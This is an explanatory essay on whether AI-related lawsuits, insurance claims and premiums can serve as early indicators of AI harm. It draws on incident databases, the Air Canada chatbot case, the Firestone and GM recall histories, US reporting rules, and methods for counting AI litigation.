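# Lawsuits and Insurance Claims as Leading Indicators of AI Failures

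## What claims, lawsuits and premiums record about AI harm

People file lawsuits and insurance claims to get compensation, and insurers set premiums to reflect the chance that they will have to pay it. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, the harm sometimes appears in these records, with a date and often a sum of money. Researchers and insurers search the records for signs of how often AI causes harm, how severe the harm is, and whether either is changing. They hope this data could serve as a leading indicator, one that changes before the thing they want to predict.

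A legislator's adviser or an insurer setting next year's prices may need to know whether AI harm rose last year, but no official body publishes a count. US agencies collect reports of aviation incidents and adverse drug events, but none does the same for AI as a whole. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes much of this gap to liability law. A company that records the harms its product causes creates documents that an opponent in court can demand to see. A government that collects those documents adds to the legal troubles of powerful firms, which makes collecting them politically difficult. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reporting only of the most serious cases, and the European reports go to market surveillance authorities rather than the public (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). Two US bills of June 2026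 would go further. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary federal programme for reporting AI flaws, and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

The closest thing to a count of AI harms comes from incident databases, public collections of reported AI incidents drawn mostly from news. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), volunteers submit articles, usually ones they happened to read. Editors then merge reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to cluster news articles. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards,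 including a Dutch data company's copyright suit against OpenAI and a warning from Elon Musk about human extinction. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three such databases, dropped the monitor's reports in which nothing harmful had happened, merged duplicates, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Counting is difficult partly because [no definition of an AI safety incident is generally accepted](), as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

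Reported AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from the AI Incident Database that Stanford's AI Index uses and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise partly reflects closer attention from journalists. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so last year's total can still change, as Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Claims and lawsuits depend less on what journalists choose to cover, because they start when someone seeks compensation. They have gaps too, which are easiest to see by following a single harm.

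### From a wrong answer to a premium

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks the chatbot on a removals company's website whether the standard contract covers her furniture for its full value in transit, and the chatbot wrongly answers that it does. A lorry crash that week destroys $60,000 worth of her belongings, and the contract entitles her to almost nothing.

| Step | Date | Who holds the record | Can the public see it? |
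|---|---|---|---|
| The event | March 2025 | The company, in its chat logs; the customer, if she took a screenshot | No |
| Her complaint | April 2025 | The company's customer-service department | Only if she or a journalist publishes it |
| Her claim: a lawyer's letter demands $60,000 | June 2025 | The company and its insurer | No |
| Her lawsuit | January 2026 | The court | Usually, including her version of events |
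| A settlement for $40,000 | October 2026 | Both sides and the insurer | The end of the case, but seldom the amount; a judgment would normally be public |
| The insurer's loss record | Opened June 2025, closed October 2026 | The insurer | At most as part of a total |
| The company's next premium | January 2027 | The insurer and the company | Rarely |

The insurer learns of this harm seven months before the public can. When the lawyer's letter arrives, the insurer sets aside a case reserve, which is its estimate of what the claim will eventually cost. This creates a private record of the loss well before anyone files a lawsuit.

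Most harms never reach a lawyer. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a classic article in the sociology of law, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat describe three early stages of a dispute: naming (recognising an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). People drop out at each stage, and formal litigation accounts for what they called a "tiny fraction" of the whole. AI may make the naming stage harder. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose lead author works for an AI insurance firm, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe that AI agents often produce plausible but wrong output while appearing to work normally. The customer would never have learned that the chatbot had misled her if the lorry had arrived safely.

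A dispute with Air Canada shows how easily a harm can stay out of the public record. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but another page of the airline's website said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt applied on 17 November. On 8 February 2023 an employee admitted in writing that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The public record is the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. It is dated 14 February 2024, fifteen months after the wrong answer and a year after the employee's admission. The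 airline had also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted. If Moffatt had taken it and dropped the matter, the tribunal would not have issued a decision.

### How liability insurance works

Property insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses. Under liability insurance, the insurer agrees to defend the policyholder against other people's claims and to pay any resulting liability up to a fixed limit, as the Utah State Bar explains. In the invented case, the removals company is the policyholder, and the customer, who has no contract with the insurer, is the third party.

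The policyholder usually pays the first part of each loss, called the retention. With a $25,000 retention, and leaving legal costs aside, the company pays $25,000 of the $40,000 settlement and the insurer pays $15,000. The insurer would pay nothing toward an $812 award. If a thousand customers lost $800 each and complained separately, their combined loss of $800,000 would far exceed that of the customer with the furniture, but it might not appear in the insurer's loss record at all.

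Even when an AI loss reaches an insurer, it can be hard to identify in the records. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that an insurer could describe the same loss as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure, a media or copyright claim, an employment claim, a crime, or something specific to AI. Many policies neither include nor exclude AI losses by name, which insurers call silent coverage. Under such a policy, an insurer could record the furniture claim as an ordinary professional error, with no mention of a chatbot. If a policy has an exclusion, wording that removes a named kind of loss from cover, the insurer stops paying for those losses even though the harm continues.

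Policies also differ in the year to which they assign a harm. An occurrence policy covers events that happen during its term, no matter when the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers claims made during its term, if the event happened after an agreed starting date. In an example from the textbook chapter *Commercial General Liability Policy and Commercial Umbrella Liability Policy*, an injury in March 1988 leads to a claim in March 1990, and the claims-made policy in force in 1990 pays. An occurrence policy would have assigned the same injury to 1988.

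The premium is the price of all this. The textbook on setting insurance prices from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, breaks it into four parts:

Premium = losses + cost of handling claims + other expenses + profit

An insurer must estimate losses when it sells a policy. It starts from past claims and adjusts for inflation and for changes in the law and in the kind of customer it insures. The textbook calls the resulting rate "an estimate of the expected value of future costs". A premium is therefore partly a forecast, although much of it is based on old losses. It can also rise because expenses or profit targets rose, even if the harm stayed the same.

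### Frequency, severity and exposure

The question of whether AI harm rose combines several questions, which insurers have standard terms for separating. Exposure is the amount of activity that could cause harm, measured in units such as one house insured for one year or one mile driven. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure. Severity is the size of a single loss, which insurers usually track as an average. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's worked example, 2,000,000 units of exposure produce 100,000 claims and $300 million in losses. Frequency is therefore 5 percent and average severity is $3,000. Multiplying them gives an average loss of $150 per unit of exposure.

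The number of claims can rise while the rate per conversation falls. Suppose that companies' chatbots handle three times as many conversations this year as last, and that claims about them double. The rate has then fallen by a third. A court administrator planning for caseloads needs the number of claims, while someone judging whether chatbots have become safer needs the rate.

Recent figures are also incomplete. Between March and June 2025, the removals customer had suffered a loss that no insurer knew about. Insurers call such losses incurred but not reported (IBNR) and set aside money for them. The delay between a harm and the claim or lawsuit about it, called the reporting lag, means that the first count for the latest year is nearly always too low.

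### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator changes after the thing it is meant to track, so every claim and lawsuit lags the harm it describes. The customer sued ten months after the chatbot answered her. But whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what it is compared with. Her lawsuit and others like it may come before a consumer regulator writes rules for chatbots, or before the same vendor's chatbot misleads customers of other removals companies. A run of American lawsuits from 2026 also gives early warning to a country where companies adopt such chatbots in 2028.

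The last two uses assume that next year's harm will resemble last year's, and people disagree about how far that holds for AI. Trout and colleagues argue that it mostly does not. They say the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and the worst incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, so models built on past losses will always lag behind the technology. Their report recommends pricing cover on tests of the AI system instead, and the lead author's employer is relevant to that recommendation. Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, similarly argues in EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) that historical data will often be a weak basis for modelling the most important future risks.

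The argument is strongest for kinds of harm that nobody has yet suffered, because there are no claims to study. It is weaker for mistakes that can recur after a company changes models. For example, a company that lets a chatbot describe its contracts without checking the answers can mislead customers with a new model as well as an old one, so an eighteen-month-old claim about that kind of harm may still be a useful warning.

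### Questions to ask of any series

How far any of these series can be relied on depends on what it counts, what it misses, how late it is, what it should be divided by to give a rate, and whether it has predicted anything. Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where this can be checked, because companies testing them there must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database.

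The database counts events that reached the news. Between January 2019 and February 2025, it recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while official reports recorded as many as 22 collisions. Minor crashes are the obvious omission. In other fields, the missing harms are often those that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single reportable event. Lawsuits probably miss these harms too, since a plaintiff has to show an injury. Companies' own reports don't fill the gap either. Of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, the firms behind the AI systems had themselves reported fewer than 2 percent.

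Reporting delays vary widely. The mean delay for the self-driving entries was 170 days, but the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026 include an allegedly wrongful arrest from June 2021. The same batch has a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older local coverage there. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

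The trend in AI incidents can reverse depending on what the count is divided by. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of self-driving incidents was flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be chance. The OECD divides by the volume of AI news and finds that incidents have shrunk as a share of it, even though they seem to attract more coverage.

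The press record was almost useless for predicting collisions. Its correlation with the official collision reports was 0.12, where 0 would mean that the two were unrelated and 1 that they moved in perfect step. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to only 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

Claims and premiums for AI have hardly been tested as leading indicators of failures. AI lawsuits are multiplying, but the insurer Allianz finds few confirmed AI losses so far. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses assumed loss sizes because systematic claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist.

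## How product regulators have used claims and lawsuits as warnings

Two American agencies have tried for decades to learn about dangerous products from claims and lawsuits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle and tyre safety, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most household goods. Their experience is probably the closest precedent for an AI indicator, and it is not very encouraging. The claims often contained an early warning, but the agencies either never received it or did not notice it.

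### The Firestone tyres

In August 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread could separate from the rest of the tyre at speed. It estimated that 6.5 million of them were still in use. Most of the reported failures were on the Ford Explorer, a popular sport utility vehicle that sometimes rolled over when a tyre failed. By October 2001 the reported death toll had reached 271 (McCallum, *Rearranging Deck Chairs on the Titanic*, 2002).

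Lawsuits were the first public sign of trouble. A few people sued as early as 1993, and by the time of the recall plaintiffs had filed 66 suits against Ford and Firestone over tyre failures. By 1996, several of the plaintiffs' lawyers had recognised a pattern that suggested a widespread defect, but they did not tell NHTSA. McCallum explains that a "no defect" finding by the agency could have badly damaged their clients' cases. No law required the lawyers to report the pattern, and the companies had begun to settle the suits confidentially.

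Firestone knew far more than any of the lawyers. The House Committee on Commerce (2001) held hearings on the recall in September 2000, and its investigators found that injury or damage claims against Firestone had risen from 16 in 1992 to 772 in 1999. The transcript is garbled for the years in between, but the figures imply 294 claims in 1997 and 384 in 1998. Firestone also knew how many tyres each factory made, so it could have calculated claim rates. Its plant in Decatur, Illinois, made 17 to 18 percent of the tyres but accounted for 57 percent of the tread separations recorded in 1999. If the plant's share of production had been steady, its tyres were failing at about six times the rate of those from the other plants. Firestone did not pass the claims to NHTSA, and no rule required it to.

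The warning that did reach NHTSA came from State Farm, which insured about one in five American cars. When a faulty product seemed to have caused a crash, the company tried to recover its costs from the manufacturer. Samuel Boyden, a researcher at its headquarters, collected reports of these claims from local offices. On 22 July 1998 he e-mailed NHTSA about 21 reports he had noticed involving Firestone's ATX tyres, 14 of them on Ford Explorers. He told the committee that he received no particular response. He raised the tyres again by telephone in the summer of 1999 and that December, although NHTSA had no record of the calls. State Farm apparently never warned Firestone of a trend. A spokesman said in August 2000 that the insurer had only asked for reimbursement, Insurance Journal reported.

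NHTSA's administrator, Sue Bailey, defended the decision not to act. By the end of 1999 Firestone had made about 47 million of the tyres, and the agency had received 46 reports about them in nine years. Any tyre can fail from wear or road hazards, so a few reports a year did not suggest a defect. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the non-profit Center for Auto Safety, replied that the agency had previously opened investigations after one or two complaints. He called State Farm's 21 claims "almost astronomical", because drivers seldom complain about tyres. When his organisation campaigned against an earlier Firestone tyre in the 1970s, it received at most 100 tyre complaints a year, compared with 15,000 about vehicles.

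Ditlow had the stronger argument. To calculate the failure rate, NHTSA took only the failures that people happened to report to it and divided them by the number of tyres Firestone had made. State Farm covered only a fifth of the market, and Boyden saw only the claims that local staff chose to send him. Firestone received claims from everywhere and had about 294 in 1997 alone. NHTSA could not have known that figure in July 1998, but it could have asked, and Bailey agreed that the agency had the power to open an initial assessment then. Fred Upton, who co-chaired the hearings, pointed out that the federal register of fatal crashes contained 29 deaths in Explorers with these tyres by the end of 1998.

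The cluster of 14 Explorers was weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Firestone had designed the tyres for that vehicle. A better test would have compared Firestone's tyres with another make on similar vehicles. NHTSA set out to make such a comparison in 2000, when it asked Goodyear for its data.

A report on Firestone tyres by KHOU, a Houston television station, prompted the investigation. After it aired on 7 February 2000, drivers, lawyers and other journalists began contacting NHTSA. The agency opened its investigation on 2 May, when it had 90 complaints and 4 reported deaths. It had more than 300 complaints and 46 reported deaths when Firestone announced the recall on 9 August, and 1,400 complaints and 88 deaths by the end of that month. Complaints rose about fifteenfold from May because people reported old failures once they heard that someone was collecting them, so an analyst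 who used the complaint count to measure harm would have greatly overestimated how much more dangerous the tyres had become.

Ford and its critics later disagreed about how much anyone could have learned from NHTSA's complaint file before the broadcast. In June 2001 the *New York Times* reported that Ford engineers had checked the file in 1999 and were reassured to find it "virtually empty", because the lawyers had not sent in their cases. Strategic Safety, a consulting firm that had been looking into the failures since 1996, rejected this in a statement carried by Just Auto. It counted 36 complaints of tyre failures on Explorers and Ford Rangers that were public on 24 June 1999, while Ford claimed that only two were available. It added that Ford was a defendant in most of the lawsuits and did not need a federal database to learn of them. The firm was defending itself against the article's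 accusation that it had tried to avoid government investigators. But its count is consistent with NHTSA's own total of 46 by the end of that year, so the file was probably small but not empty.

Boyden's e-mail preceded the investigation by 21 months and the recall by just over two years. It is one of the clearest examples of a claims record giving a regulator advance warning, but people remember it because the tyres turned out to be bad. State Farm exchanged information with NHTSA on about 150 investigations and evaluations a year, mostly at the agency's request. It is unclear from this case how many of the insurer's unprompted tips came to nothing, so it is hard to say how often a regulator should act on an e-mail like Boyden's.

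### The TREAD Act and early warning reports

Congress responded within weeks, passing the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in October 2000. The act required NHTSA to make manufacturers report signs of possible defects. The agency issued the rules in July 2002, and larger manufacturers must now file early warning reports every quarter. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, describes what these reports contain.

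| What a carmaker files each quarter | In what form |
|---|---|
| Claims and notices of death or injury | One entry per incident, with the vehicle, the date and the components allegedly at fault |
| Property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports | Totals for each model and component category |
| Field reports, which describe a failure seen in use, except those from dealers and routine product evaluations | Copies of the documents |
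| Production | Number of vehicles made |

These duties apply to companies that make at least 5,000 cars a year, and similar ones apply to tyre companies that make at least 15,000 tyres in a line. Smaller companies need to report only claims and notices about deaths. Vehicle reports go back nine model years. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about recalls abroad. This closes a gap that mattered in the Firestone case, when Ford replaced Explorer tyres in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries in 1999 without having to inform the agency.

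The rules put the duty on the companies that hold the most claims. They left out plaintiffs' lawyers, and McCallum argued that Congress should include them. In August 2001 the American Bar Association had relaxed its model ethics rule so that lawyers could reveal a client's confidences to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The change did not require lawyers to disclose anything, and it did not reduce the risk to their clients of an official finding that the product was sound. The rules also left out insurers, so State Farm remained free to stop sharing its claims.

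### What NHTSA did with the reports

Starting in February 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled 8.7 million vehicles because of a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths. That month, the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit that examined what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had known about the defect.

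NHTSA had held data on the ignition switch defect since 2003. Over the next decade, GM sent the agency about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models GM later recalled, and the agency received 9,266 complaints about them. Those totals include other problems with the models, but some of the reports described the switch fault exactly. In September 2003, a Saturn Ion driver reported that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee touched the keys. Contractors filed the complaint under "Unknown or Other" and under headlight switches. GM filed one employee's account of the fault under engine and engine cooling, another's under electrical, and a service bulletin about it under steering. Anyone who counted reports by category would have seen small numbers in several unrelated categories.

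The rules gave manufacturers 24 broad categories to cover vehicles that can have more than 15,000 components. A manufacturer could put a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system, and NHTSA's analysts declined to advise on which to choose. According to agency staff, some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their field reports to avoid the word "fire".

One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports to NHTSA. Agency employees called the company about inconsistencies in the reports in late 2011 or early 2012, but NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company itself disclosed the omission in October 2014. NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check their reports. The director of its defects office told the auditors that the office relied on the "honor system".

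Few people were available to read the complaints and reports that did arrive. One employee screened about 330 consumer complaints a day while spending half his time on other duties. He set aside about 90 percent of them, and eight colleagues examined the rest. Employees who interpreted the statistical tests told the auditors they had no training in statistics. Some employees avoided the manufacturers' reports because these were filed quarterly and the information could be months old.

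The most telling failure involved a document that GM had sent as required. In 2007 two NHTSA employees reviewed the file on a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash. It contained a Wisconsin state trooper's report that named the ignition switch as a likely reason the air bags had not deployed. Neither recorded the link. Later that year the agency considered investigating air bags that failed to deploy in the Cobalt and the Ion, but decided against it without recording why. The employee assigned to watch the issue left in 2008, and the division's chief did not reassign the job.

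### Telling a defect from chance

The auditors also criticised NHTSA's statistics, and this criticism is the most relevant to anyone building an indicator from claims. The agency ran several statistical tests on the manufacturers' totals but had no base case, an estimate of the results expected if no vehicle had a defect. Without one, it could not distinguish a real rise from ordinary variation.

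An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose an agency watches 50 vehicle models in each of 24 categories, which makes 1,200 series, and each series averages one claim a quarter when nothing is wrong. If claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in any quarter follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Where λ is the average, the chance of exactly k claims is:

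P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If a series averages one claim a quarter, the chances of zero, one, two and three claims are 36.8, 36.8, 18.4 and 6.1 percent, which leaves a 1.9 percent chance of four or more. An analyst with a single series could reasonably treat four claims as a warning, but across 1,200 series, four or more would occur by chance about 23 times a quarter, or 91 times a year. At the time of the Firestone recall, NHTSA opened between 80 and 100 defect investigations in a typical year, so these false alarms could have accounted for all of them.

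Raising the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it makes real defects harder to catch. The table is based on a hypothetical defect that triples the rate in one series, from one claim a quarter to three.

| Claims in a quarter that set off an alarm | False alarms per quarter across 1,200 series | Chance of catching the defect in a given quarter | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 23 | 35% | About 8 months |
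| 5 or more | 4 | 18% | About 16 months |
| 6 or more | Fewer than 1 | 8% | About 3 years |

Adding up several quarters somewhat improves the trade-off between false alarms and missed defects. An alarm set at ten claims in a calendar year would go off falsely about ten times a year across all 1,200 series and would catch the defect in about three years out of four, but the analyst has to wait for the year's total.

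Real claims are less regular than those in this model. They come in bunches when the news covers a product, as the Firestone complaints did, and the normal number rises as more people use the product. The auditors' statistical experts recommended out-of-sample testing, which does not depend on the model being exactly right. An analyst looks for a signal in one part of the data, then checks whether it also appears in the part set aside. NHTSA had done this for only one of its tests on the totals, and only when it first introduced that test.

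### What changed after the audit

NHTSA began reorganising its defects office in 2016. It modernised its databases and introduced a priority score that combines a possible defect's severity and frequency. Staff in the relevant divisions grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. The Inspector General's office found modest results in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). NHTSA opened an average of 18 preliminary investigations a year from 2015 to 2017 and 17 a year from 2018 to 2021. The auditors sampled 27 investigations of various kinds from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed their deadlines. The preliminary investigations in the sample had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. The priority score was missing from 41 percent of records.

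Those figures understate what the office achieves, because manufacturers often recall a product after talking to NHTSA and before it opens an investigation. The agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019, but the audit's figures do not show how many of them began with an early warning report.

NHTSA's own evaluation of the reports, which Congress had ordered, came out in the same month as the audit. NHTSA concluded that records of individual incidents, including death and injury claims and copies of field reports, had been the most useful. Totals of consumer complaints and field reports had been the least useful and a heavy burden on the companies that compiled them. This is consistent with the ignition switch case, since a reader can recognise a knee knocking against a key ring in a written account, whatever category the report is in. American anaesthetists have also long studied closed claims (those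 settled, decided or dropped) file by file.

NHTSA listed 24 possible improvements that it expected to propose as new rules. Manufacturers would file death, injury and property damage claims monthly instead of quarterly. They would list each property damage claim separately and state whether a claim was a lawsuit, an insurer's demand for reimbursement or a contact from a customer. They would also send field reports and crash-recorder data for incidents they had investigated, without waiting for the agency to ask. In 2021 the agency had requested further documents on every fatal incident but on only 18 percent of those with injuries alone.

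### Section 37 and the third lawsuit

The CPSC has had a reporting rule based specifically on lawsuits since 1990. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the main reporting duty for makers of household goods, covers defects and unreasonable risks, and a company can dispute whether its product has either. Congress worried that companies were reporting too little, so it added Section 37, which counts lawsuits instead. Under the text in CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act*, a manufacturer must report when at least three lawsuits over death or grievous bodily injury, all involving the same product model, end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a fixed two-year period. Grievous injuries include amputations, disfigurement and severe burns. The report is due within 30 days of the third outcome and need not give the amount of any settlement.

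The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) counts several suits from one incident as a single suit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the three suits need not involve the same kind of injury or the same alleged cause, and the reports are confidential. Jonathan Judge (2021), a lawyer who advises companies on product safety, describes Section 37 in *Consumer Product Manufacturers* as a backup for Section 15 because it leaves "virtually no room for interpretation".

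The duty to report begins only after three lawsuits have ended, and the fixed two-year periods can prevent it from arising at all. The first period began on 1 January 1991, and the count resets at the start of every odd-numbered year. Suppose a model of space heater severely burns people in three homes in the spring of 2022, and each victim sues by the end of that year. Two of the suits settle in October and December 2024, and the third settles in January 2025. The manufacturer has nothing to report, because two settlements fall in the 2023–2024 period and one in the 2025–2026 period. If the third suit had settled a few weeks earlier, the report would have been due by the end of January 2025, nearly three years after the fires. A company that can choose when to settle may therefore have some control over whether it must report.

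The bill that became Section 37 would originally have required a company to alert the CPSC much earlier, when someone filed a single lawsuit alleging death or serious injury, according to FOX6's *Product safety warning system concerns* (2021), which summarises an investigation by the non-profit magazine Consumer Reports. In the heater example, the agency would have heard about the lawsuit in 2022.

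There is little evidence of how often companies file Section 37 reports. Consumer Reports found that the CPSC rarely learns of the lawsuits that the section is meant to reveal, and that in 25 years the authorities had cited only two companies for failing to report them. KSAT's *How early warnings about dangerous products may be missed* (2021) lists three products from that investigation that people had linked to severe injuries: a fire extinguisher, a lawn mower and a nail gun that shot nails sideways. The small number of citations could mean that most companies comply, or that nobody checks. In a note in the U.S. Code, Congress tells the CPSC to compare how many reports it receives under Section 37 and Section 15, but without naming brands, so even complete totals would not help someone who wanted to know about a particular product.

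FOX6 attributes the rarity of reports to the length of lawsuits, which often last more than two years. That is only part of the explanation, since a suit can begin long before the period in which it counts. Long suits delay a report, but a report can also never become due because the outcomes are spread across different periods.

A manufacturer can also know about lawsuits for years without reporting the hazard. In 2025 Royal Sovereign, which sold portable air conditioners, pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to report on time a fire hazard it knew about from complaints and lawsuits. According to the government's account, as described by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the company knew of at least 16 fires and kept distributing the machines for another four years. By 2016 the machines had caused at least 42 fires, including one that year in which a woman died. The recall notice came in 2021.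 The company agreed to a civil penalty of $16.025 million.

### Who must report, what triggers action and who looks

Manufacturers are the natural choice to report claims because they receive them from everywhere. They also have the most to lose, so a regulator needs another source to check them against, and insurers are a good one. State Farm wanted its money back from Firestone and had no reason to protect the tyre's reputation. An insurer with many policyholders can also see a pattern that each policyholder would miss.

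With AI, it is less obvious who the manufacturer is. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would put the duty on certain model developers, but the developer of the model behind the removals company's chatbot might never have heard of the customer's claim. A rule that covered only developers would probably miss many such claims.

The choice of trigger depends on what the regulator plans to do next. A new lawsuit is an allegation that may be false, so a single filing is a good reason to send a regulator a short notice but a poor reason to order a recall. Section 37 requires something close to proof before the agency is told anything, which gives up the main advantage of a warning, that it comes early. If lawmakers want a minimum number of suits, they could count filings over any 24 consecutive months. Counting filings would bring the notice forward, and using any 24-month period would remove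 the reset every odd-numbered year.

Lower triggers produce more reports for analysts to read. Each of the 23 chance alarms per quarter in the example above might take an analyst only a day or two to dismiss, if the agency has the files and the analyst knows the product. In 2015 NHTSA had four people, including one statistician, in the division that handled early warning reports. By 2023 it was asking Congress for money to hire another 26 people to investigate defects and manage recalls.

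## Counting AI lawsuits

One count of new AI lawsuits rose from 22 in 2024 to 94 in 2025, an increase of 327 percent. Another rose by 137 percent and a third by 35 percent. Courts do not label cases as AI cases, so anyone counting them has to decide which to include. Lawyers, insurers and consultants made most of these decisions for their own purposes, and a list that suits a copyright lawyer may be of little use to someone looking for signs that AI systems are failing more often.

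### Building a count

Counting AI lawsuits requires a definition of an AI case. George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation (*DAIL*) uses a broad one that covers hiring, lending and criminal-sentencing algorithms, self-driving car crashes, and some suits about statistics or data protection that may not directly involve AI. A researcher tracking harm could use a narrower definition and count only cases in which the complaint alleges that an AI system's output or action injured someone.

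The definition must also specify the technology. J.S. Held (2026), a consulting firm that supplies expert witnesses in AI disputes, describes the legal search tool in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* as generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a US appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI in September 2026. Careful researchers counting generative AI suits could therefore disagree about whether to include this case.

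Software can find possible AI lawsuits, but someone has to read them to decide which ones count. Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* reports that 69 federal appellate opinions since 2016 mentioned AI, but people who read them judged that AI mattered legally in only 27.

The researcher then chooses between complaints, which open a lawsuit, and written opinions, which explain judges' decisions. Opinions are easier to search, and their facts have usually been tested to some extent, but they come late. Anyone who waits for a published decision "might be a year or two behind", says the creator of the George Washington database in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI*. Many suits also settle before a judge decides whether AI caused the harm. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that the parties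 in one of the leading wrongful-death cases against an AI company have settled in principle on undisclosed terms. Complaints are better for early warning, provided that everyone who uses the count remembers that they are allegations.

Federal courts are the easiest to search because they share one electronic records system, PACER, but a count limited to them misses a lot. The plaintiffs' law firm Edelson (2026) notes that people have also sued over chatbots in state courts, and Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada went to a Canadian tribunal. The choice of courts also affects which kinds of case are counted. Ocean Tomo, part of J.S. Held, reports that California, New York and Illinois account for about three-fifths of US AI suits. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue over face and fingerprint scans, so a count that covers Illinois will contain many suits over systems that worked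 as intended. Researchers should keep the same list of courts from year to year, because the cases from an added court would look like a rise in harm.

The next step is to account for duplicates, because courts often consolidate suits that make the same allegations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated master chart of copyright, DMCA and other claims in suits* (2025) shows that two copyright suits, *O'Nan v. Databricks* and *Makkai v. Databricks*, became one case. A federal panel can also send related suits from across the country to a single judge, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. The case list at bots.law includes one for the copyright suits against OpenAI. The *New York Times* suit in that group, filed in 2023, had reached its third amended complaint by August 2026, according to the law firm Jones Walker, but it still counts as one lawsuit.

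Merging lawsuits can change a trend substantially. If 30 of the 94 suits from 2025 repeated earlier ones, removing them would cut that year's growth from 327 to 191 percent. The total also depends on whether the researcher is counting lawsuits or incidents. Edelson has brought more than one suit over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, on 10 February 2026. These are separate lawsuits about a single event, so it makes sense to keep both totals.

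Each remaining case gets a table row with columns for the harm, the system, the defendant's role and the date of the harm. The role column separates companies that develop AI from companies that deploy it. Courts and regulators generally hold the deployer responsible, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But in *Mobley v. Workday* a federal judge let age-discrimination claims proceed against the company that makes the hiring software. Sometimes the AI company sues. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024) counted 46 US copyright suits against AI companies by 30 June 2025, but one of them was filed by the search and browser company Brave Software against the publisher Dow Jones.

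The date of harm lets an analyst calculate how long a harm took to reach court. The date is easy to identify for a crash or a death, but hiring software might reject the same person many times over several years. In that case, the coder should enter the dates of the first and last rejections.

Another column should record whether a court found that AI was involved or a party only alleged it. A report listed by Newsroom America describes a tracker of AI failures that included a Nebraska case. The lawyer in that case denied using AI to write the passage in question, and the court did not establish that AI was responsible.

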